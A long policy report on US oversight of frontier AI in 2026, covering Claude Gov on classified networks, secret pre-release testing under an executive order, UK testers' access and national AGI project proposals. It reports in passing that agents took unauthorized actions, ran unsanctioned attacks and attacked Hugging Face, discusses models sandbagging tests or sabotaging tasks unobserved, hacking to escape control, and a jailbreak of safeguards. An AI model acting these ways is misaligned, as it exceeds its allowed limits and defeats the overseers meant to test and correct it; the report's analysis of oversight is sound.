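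In March the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Officials expected to finish moving classified work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). They also described early use of frontier models tuned for the military. There seems to be no public confirmation that the move is complete.

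The department's best-known usage figures are for GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work. It announced in May that more than 1.3 million people had used the portal, but it has published no comparable figures for classified networks. GenAI.mil offered Google's Gemini first, and Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) describes the arrival of two more models at the end of August.

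### How the government versions differ

Anthropic trains the public version of Claude to behave well, runs software that detects harmful requests and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Claude Gov differs. Its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its usage policy allows work such as offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

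Loosening a model's restrictions makes sense for some government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A disease agency has to ask questions that would look alarming from an ordinary customer. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It promised to supply only models with safety training, and it kept control of the filters around them, which it says it can update. The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI engineers with clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. As described, these safeguards are much stronger than Claude Gov's logging.

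The military apparently wanted a less restrictive model. In September 2026 The Intercept published a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that it had rejected this wording and that the document was an early draft. Biddle reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract, then told the reporters hours later to disregard the confirmation. The Pentagon supports OpenAI's account, which may well be correct, but confirming it would require the full contract, which the government has not released in unredacted form.

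### What each stage of testing checks

A model goes through several kinds of approval before it reaches a classified network, and most of them do not cover how the model behaves.

| Stage | Who does it | What it mainly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The model's abilities, behavior and safeguards |
| Company vetting | The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency | Whether the company can be trusted with secrets |
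| Security authorization | Government security officials, often with a cloud provider | Whether the system protects its data and keeps intruders out |
| Evaluation before use | The Defense Department and cloud providers | Security again, and how well the model does the intended work |
| Weapons review, where it applies | Military testers and senior officials | Whether a weapon works as intended and leaves people enough control |

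Anthropic's facilities received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government also authorized Claude at the highest security levels for unclassified cloud systems. Classified systems need a further authorization. Officials check things like who can log in, how the system encrypts data and whether it records intrusions. These checks cover the system's security, not the model's behavior, so a model that gives dangerous advice or deceives its users could pass them all.

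The pre-deployment evaluation comes closest to a safety test. According to the court order, cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before anyone can use it for operations. They give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with earlier results. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the evaluation and can only respond to feedback. The testers' independence from the developer is valuable, but they work for the customer. Nobody has published the test questions, the results or the passing score. Testing whether a model can summarize intelligence well won't show whether it would sabotage a task when it thought nobody was watching.

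It is also unclear how much expertise the testers have. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) argues that the teams who buy AI for federal agencies generally lack the skills, test environments and threat information to judge a frontier model's hacking abilities. She was writing about agencies in general, and the Pentagon has specialists that most agencies lack. Its independent office for operational testing examines major military systems under realistic conditions, but Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025. The office may never test a chatbot acquired through a prototype contract.

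The contracts also make the developers advisers on the risks of their own models. All four companies agreed in 2025 to give the Pentagon "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers that future models might bring. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The developers know the most about their models, so the Pentagon should consult them, but relying on their forecasts is a problem if nobody else with access can contradict them.

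Stricter rules apply to weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve some weapons before development and again before use. But the directive covers weapon systems, and a language model that suggests targets to an analyst may not count as one, even if the analyst accepts nearly every suggestion. Senator Warren, a Democrat, asked Hegseth how the department checks the accuracy of AI-produced targeting information (Warren, 2026). No public document answers that question in any detail.

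### What an air gap does to safety work

Once the government has installed a model on an isolated network, the developer may learn almost nothing about what happens to it. Anthropic told the courts that it cannot read the military's prompts to Claude, change the model or shut it down, and no one contradicted this. A developer would normally search a commercial model's logs for misuse and strange behavior, but on the classified network Anthropic had to wait for the military to tell it about a problem.

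The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the US military had used Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran. An American strike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whether the military had used the company's tools in that strike, he said he did not know, and the public does not know either. If Claude did contribute to a mistake, the people who trained it may have had no chance to find out why.

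A developer in that position can ask questions, but doing so can damage its relationship with the government. A Pentagon official complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and cited this as one reason to treat the company as a security risk. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the operation. Other suppliers will probably be more careful about asking questions.

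Fixes also take longer. To fix a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than patch the existing one, and the new model then goes through the security tests and evaluations again. OpenAI needed one business day to fix the flaw that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. On an isolated network, the same repair could take weeks, depending on whether it involved the model itself or a filter outside it. The administration acknowledged the general lag in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum ordered agencies to close the "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

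A more basic problem is that outside researchers cannot get the version the military uses. UK AISI could test GPT-6 Astra and report that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. If the Pentagon runs a specially tuned version of that model, the tuning might have made this behavior better or worse, and no one without access could tell. People studying the public version may also never learn of faults found in classified use, because a report that quotes a secret prompt is itself secret.

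OpenAI's cleared staff could solve part of this. They can look at the system directly and improve its filters, and they may recognize a fault that a military user would miss. But they cannot describe what they see to most of their colleagues, and they are not outside reviewers, because they answer to the developer.

Isolation helps safety by making remote theft harder and keeping out saboteurs, including any at the developer. It also means the model that testers approved stays the same until someone deliberately replaces it. But every installation creates another copy of the weights to guard. A theft from a classified network would probably be classified too, so outsiders cannot judge how well the protection has worked.

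### Who sets the limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the company's usage policy. In late 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. Hegseth answered that no supplier would have a veto over the military.

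When Anthropic refused the government's final terms in February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or interfere with national security systems. On August 27 the district court in California set aside one such designation and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, under a different and broader law from 2018 (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

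In the lawsuits, the government first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It had largely abandoned that claim by August, when it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But it still argued that Anthropic could build its own moral judgments into a model beforehand without telling anyone. The appeals court accepted a version of this concern, which matters well beyond Anthropic. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military could not keep using a model "trapped in amber".

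This argument is technically sound, but changing suppliers does not solve the problem it describes. If the Pentagon's evaluators cannot be expected to find behavior that Anthropic has hidden in a model, they could also miss behavior hidden by a spy at OpenAI or Google, or a fault that nobody intended. The district judge noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why testing before deployment would be insufficient.

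Hegseth had a better argument about authority. Voters can remove the officials who decide how to fight a war, but not Amodei. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work. Anthropic's case was strongest where it rested on knowledge of the product. A manufacturer that says its machine is unsafe for a job is giving technical advice, even if it also has moral objections. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her appeals court dissent that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. That would discourage the companies that know most about a model from insisting on limits.

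OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but says it kept its own limits through filters, staff and contract terms. The part of the contract it published bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read alone, this clause lets the government change the limit by changing its policy. OpenAI says the contract holds the military to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The published text gives the 2023 date of the weapons directive, but only in a sentence about testing. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was describing a rival that had just won the business. OpenAI criticized other developers for relying mainly on usage policies, and the court's account of Claude Gov suggests this criticism was fair.

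The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5, directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, where the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing. OpenAI could presumably still update its filters with approval, but a filter that blocked a lawful military request might look a lot like preventing use.

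The memorandum also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had prohibited some uses and required extra checks on others. The new memorandum ordered rules on several subjects in their place. The Pentagon had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could radically change American policy on AI in war. Defense and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, for publication "where appropriate". Standard methods could be an improvement because they would let agencies compare results. But the public text does not require review by anyone outside the government, and it leaves responsibility for lawful use with commanders and agency heads.

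A classified annex was also due within 90 days. The public memorandum defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and analyzing malfunctions, but never uses the term again. The rules for handling incidents may be in the annex, which outside researchers cannot read.

### Mythos and the weaknesses in classified systems

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its networks, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic's Mythos, a more powerful model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic briefed senior officials on it before releasing it to select organizations in April 2026. News reports cited by the district court said that even the NSA had begun using it.

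In June the public learned that testers had tried Mythos against the US government's classified systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on June 11 that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. On June 23 an unnamed official gave a milder account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

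The two accounts could describe the same tests. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker might be able to use, and testers often find many that don't let them break in. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and receives classified briefings, so he was in a position to know. But he was repeating someone else's remark in a hearing on another subject, and he may have left out important conditions.

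The most important missing detail is where Mythos started. If testers installed it inside an isolated network and gave it an ordinary user's account, the result would show that one disloyal employee with a good model could do great damage. If it reached an isolated network from the internet, the finding would be far worse, because the air gap would have failed. The public also does not know how many systems the testers tried, whether defenders were trying to stop the model, or how many of the weaknesses the government has since fixed.

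Even the milder account is a reason for caution about relying on isolation to make AI safe. The military plans to run AI agents inside these networks, and an agent that behaved badly there would already be past the outer defenses. The danger is also not confined to one company's model. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were arguing against restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the difference. If they were right, though, foreign intelligence services may soon find some of the same weaknesses.

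This is also the best evidence so far that testing on classified systems can produce useful results. The testers could apparently examine real secret networks, which ordinary outside researchers could not do, and they reported to people who could order repairs.

### What Congress has been told

Warren complained in July that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of how it planned to use AI on classified networks, or of its testing and safeguards. She asked for the full terms of all eight agreements and for how the department compares different companies' models before choosing one for a task. She wanted answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible. Some members of the armed services and intelligence committees may have learned more in closed briefings, as a few congressional leaders did about the Manhattan Project.

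Most of what the public has seen came from litigation. The Intercept and a legal group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. OpenAI's February 27 agreement has a "System Oversight" section, which would presumably show who checks the model after deployment, but the government redacted all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks.

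## The secret US framework for testing unreleased models

Since June 2026 the American government has also been reviewing commercial models before their release. It keeps most of the process secret, including the tests, the threshold for review and even the rules, although the models will soon be on sale. On the military's classified networks, by contrast, outsiders can't see how a model behaves in use.

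### What Executive Order 14409 says

The government was already testing frontier models under agreements with the companies. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from 2024, and CAISI reached similar ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI published some of its results, including evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

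Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, gave the leading role to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They had 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The tests also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, is only consulted.

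The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

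The order puts the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. The order also does not define "access", so government testers might get the weights or might only be able to send prompts.

Under a final clause, nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can therefore decline to take part, at least on paper.

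Within days of the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting CAISI and that officials had told it to stop publishing its test results. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let the center keep publishing as far as possible. He supported a larger role for the NSA, but he argued that open results help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

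### From export controls to a finished framework

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had 90 minutes to do so, according to the *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy. The complaint also states that no one had previously used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

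The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

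Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. But the government does not seem to have published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the shutdown was a mistake. The department let a few approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on June 30. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to end the dispute.

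OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience in late June, when two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and the model came out the next day.

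OpenAI executives pointed out in June that the voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. So the government was influencing when companies released models, and to whom, before it had finished writing the rules. Google also gave officials early access to a model in July, Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

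On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, but it would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" information to everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day, officials went through the framework with the leading AI companies, which agreed to it. Smaller developers did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

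People familiar with that meeting said the review would cover only closed models, which their developers do not release for others to download and run (GigaLaw, *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*). The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported soon afterwards that officials were considering adding open models. Excluding open models would leave a large gap, because a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

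The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The center is a left-leaning research group and a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its claim. A company deciding whether to refuse a request would remember that the government had shut down a competitor's best models in an evening. No developer is publicly known to have refused and faced the consequences, so the claim is untested.

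### The lawsuit and the 60 withheld pages

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records on the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and sued them on September 1. It requested the framework's text, the names of the participants, the way officials choose trusted partners and the legal basis for the program. It also requested the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order created for sharing information about software flaws and fixing them. It did not ask for the secret tests or the threshold.

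The first documents, totaling 132 pages, arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement on documents. The government then refused to produce the key ones anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

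The National Cyber Director's office refused the request in a letter dated October 30. It found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list that came with the letter.

| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
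| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, in this case a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government argues that the partners' names come from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

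The use of Exemption 1 is surprising because in August a White House official had spoken of the framework as unclassified. That official may have been speaking loosely, or officials may have classified the framework later. The 2009 order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official directs it. The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which does not quite match the wording for any of the three classification levels.

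Exemption 5's protection for deliberations generally applies before a decision, and the White House had called the framework complete. The government's claim about presidential communications may be stronger. It cited only the draft executive order as the program's legal basis, and it is withholding that order too. The letters about trusted partners begin on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving customers before the rules were final.

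No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December 2026.

### Britain's testers lose access, then regain it

In September UK AISI began to lose its early access to American models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without first giving it to the institute, though comparable American organizations had received it. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

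Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist to match the administration. But at about the same time, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the British government cited that test as evidence that cooperation was continuing.

More models followed on September 22, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This time the reported reason was clearer: the White House, through the National Cyber Director's office, had asked that American officials test new models first. Kelly quotes an official who told *Politico* that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy could also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. It would fit the Astra test if American officials had finished testing Astra first, but no one has confirmed that.

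The administration's stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. This is a reasonable concern if a model can find serious flaws in American networks. But a short delay can remove most of the value of a pre-release test, because once the model is public, the developer can't fix a problem before customers encounter it.

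Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank in London, expected the access to keep shrinking as Washington came to treat its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing compulsory, since an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

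On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had withdrawn the request, so developers could again give UK AISI models before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access (Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026)). It is unclear whether UK AISI received Anthropic's next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before their launch. Outsiders also don't know whether the framework itself limits sharing with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*.

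### Why keep the tests secret?

Officials have said little in public to defend the secrecy, beyond citing national security and noting that the framework is still changing. But there is a good case for hiding the tests themselves.

If developers know the questions, they can train a model on them, and the score is then a poor measure of the model's general ability. The usual worry is inflated scores, but here a company might prefer a low score, because a model below the threshold avoids the review. It could train the model to fail the known hacking tasks while leaving it good at similar ones. A secret test makes this much harder.

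Publishing the tests could also help attackers. A realistic hacking test may use unfixed software flaws, and detailed results would show which attacks worked and which models were best at them. Attackers might even learn something from the threshold about which attacks American networks cannot withstand.

These arguments do not justify hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favors light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Groups from the left and the right asked for the framework's release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

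De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some of the testing should be classified. She points to export controls, where the government has long kept its assessment methods secret but published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them. The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training. Some American proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵.

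De Mooy concedes that a developer can stay just under a public threshold of this kind, a weakness that secrecy is meant to avoid, and that further training can make a model much more capable for little extra computing. She would use the threshold only to decide which models need a closer look. She also wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed and with what result, and a time limit after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Officials could publish nearly all of this without revealing any test questions.

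### Errors and favoritism that outsiders cannot see

Under the order, the NSA helps write the test, and its director decides which models are covered. The NSA has great expertise in hacking, and its verdict on the Skipjack cipher turned out to be largely right. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The order does not require anyone outside the government, such as an independent research center, to check the NSA's decisions.

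An overly strict decision may provoke a public complaint, as the June shutdown did, but an overly lenient one is much harder to notice. If the NSA clears a dangerous model, outside researchers may discover the danger after release, but they will not know whether the agency missed it or saw it and judged it acceptable. They also will not be able to suggest a better test, because they will not know what the agency's test measured.

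Secrecy makes favoritism just as hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delays a company's product to help a competitor the president's family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the government does now influence who gets early access. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI need government approval for the partner lists of their restricted cybersecurity programs. De Mooy says roughly 100 organizations have been approved.

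Outsiders can conclude little about why the administration treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently in June. According to De Mooy, Anthropic's models were shut down for 19 days, whereas OpenAI was able to release GPT-5.6 to selected partners and then to everyone about two weeks later. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already in public use when officials heard about the jailbreak, which could justify a more drastic response. But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, and a federal judge later found that it had unlawfully punished the company in that dispute. Someone independent would have to compare the evidence on both models to determine whether security concerns or a grudge explained the difference.

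The framework itself has apparently not leaked, although several companies have seen it. Journalists have learned about the meetings and some of the terms from unnamed officials and participants, who can choose what to reveal.

### Who tests for misaligned behavior?

The order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning how well a model can hack. It does not cover misaligned behavior, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving its testers or ignoring the limits of a task. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argued that policymakers should ask both what a criminal could do with such a model and what the model itself will do when it has a difficult goal, some freedom and imperfect limits.

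The two subjects overlap, because hacking would be very useful to a model trying to escape human control. The NSA's threshold may therefore catch many of the models that people worried about misalignment would want to examine. But a hacking benchmark usually gives a model a target and measures whether it succeeds, so a high score on the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face would not have predicted the attack. De Mooy also points out that current policies and laws largely overlook how agents behave in groups.

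Government testers could look for this behavior during their 30 days, and the framework may include such tests. Protect Democracy complains that outside evaluators cannot find out whether it does. Those evaluators may therefore be duplicating thorough government tests, or wrongly assuming that someone has done them.

The public evidence on misalignment comes mostly from the developers, UK AISI and private evaluators such as METR. In August UK AISI's testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorized actions. The September restrictions therefore kept new models from one of the few government bodies known to look for such behavior. Private evaluators may make up for some of the lost testing. In September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had investigated OpenAI's security incidents, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising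 AI transparency concerns* (2026).

OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, and other developers could use them to look for the same fault. If government testers saw similar behavior in an unreleased model, the order would let them share their assessment with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they would have no duty to warn anyone else.

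## Proposals for a national AGI project

Private companies built the AI models that run on the military's classified networks and those that the government tests before release. In a national AGI project, the government would build AGI itself or take control of the companies that did. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) reported that no national government was publicly known to run even a frontier AI project in mid-2025. But several people have described how a national AGI project should work, and they disagree about whether outsiders would get to check it.

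Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, did the most to start the debate with his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get AGI first. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, asked for "moonshot" programs on the same model. Harris and Harris (2025) gave much more detail in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The two brothers, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything.

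Some people support a government takeover for reasons other than worry about China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants to take a dangerous technology away from "oligarchs". On the other side, Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Other writers have looked for safer designs or alternatives. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out how to make a government project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares a single project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A later Forethought note, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty. Bostrom would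 leave AGI to companies with shareholders around the world.

The most discussed plan of 2026 is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July. *AI 2040*, whose writers include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to make nearly all AI research public. It calls this proposal Plan A.

| Proposal | Who would run it | How secret | Who outside could inspect it | Who could stop it |
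|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | The US government, with AI and cloud companies | Very: cleared staff and air-gapped data centers | Nobody named | The president and Congress |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | Companies with federal contracts | Not stated | Nobody named | Congress, by cutting off money |
| Forethought, December 2024 (several projects) | Competing companies under regulation | Strong protection for weights | Competitors and regulators | Possibly a central body that approves larger models |
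| Harris and Harris, April 2025 | Companies, supervised by the Energy Department | Very: remote sites and monitored staff | Audit and evaluation groups, with no defined powers | Several project leaders, who must agree on major steps |
| Bostrom, 2025 | One or more companies | Company secrecy, plus staff vetting if the government insists | The host government, perhaps through an oversight board | The host government |
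| Hastings-Woodhouse, September 2025 | The US government | Very: air-gapped data centers | A board of civilian experts | The board, the president and, briefly, any technical employee |
| Forethought, undated (international project) | Companies hired by a US-led group of countries | Very: encrypted weights, split among countries | Nobody named, though member governments share control | The United States by vote, founding members by kill switch |
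| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Companies in many countries | Public research, secret weights | American and Chinese auditors, and in many respects anyone | American and Chinese regulators |

Only Hastings-Woodhouse and the AI Futures Project make outside review central to their proposals. Harris and Harris mention it in passing. Bostrom and Forethought also mention it in passing, but they are more interested in who would own and control AGI. Aschenbrenner and the commission leave it out.

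### Plans without a reviewer

In a recommendation only a few sentences long, the commission asks Congress to give the executive branch money and long-term contracting powers, and to give AI suppliers the same priority for materials that the Pentagon gives its most urgent programs. The recommendation doesn't mention secrecy or safety testing, so it may leave out outside reviewers only because nobody had worked out the details.

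In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. He thinks a government with courts, elections and a military chain of command would be a better guardian of superintelligence than a startup's board. But none of those institutions can test a model, and Congress did little to oversee the Manhattan Project. His security rules would allow the government to admit a few cleared reviewers, but he does not assign anyone to that role.

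### The Gladstone plan

Harris and Harris concluded from their interviews that the government would manage the day-to-day work of a national AGI project badly. They propose that companies build the AI while the Energy Department supervises security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Everyone they asked agreed that the project's demand for electricity would reveal it to China, so it could not be completely secret. Congress and the press would therefore at least know what to ask about, which they did not during the Manhattan Project in 1943.

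Harris and Harris's plan takes the danger from the AI itself seriously. Among 12 current and former researchers at leading companies, typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ran from 10% to 80%. Harris and Harris want several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as strategy, security or control, to approve any risky training run. They relay a former intelligence official's idea of an ombudsman for AI control, with some authority over the whole project. They also want the oversight team to talk directly to researchers, because researchers and officials complained to them that companies filter what the government hears.

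But these are all insiders, and the ombudsman would report to the project's leaders. Harris and Harris mention outsiders in only one sentence, where they write that the project will need organizations with expertise in AI auditing, evaluation and control. They don't specify what those organizations could see, whether they could publish anything, or what would happen if they objected.

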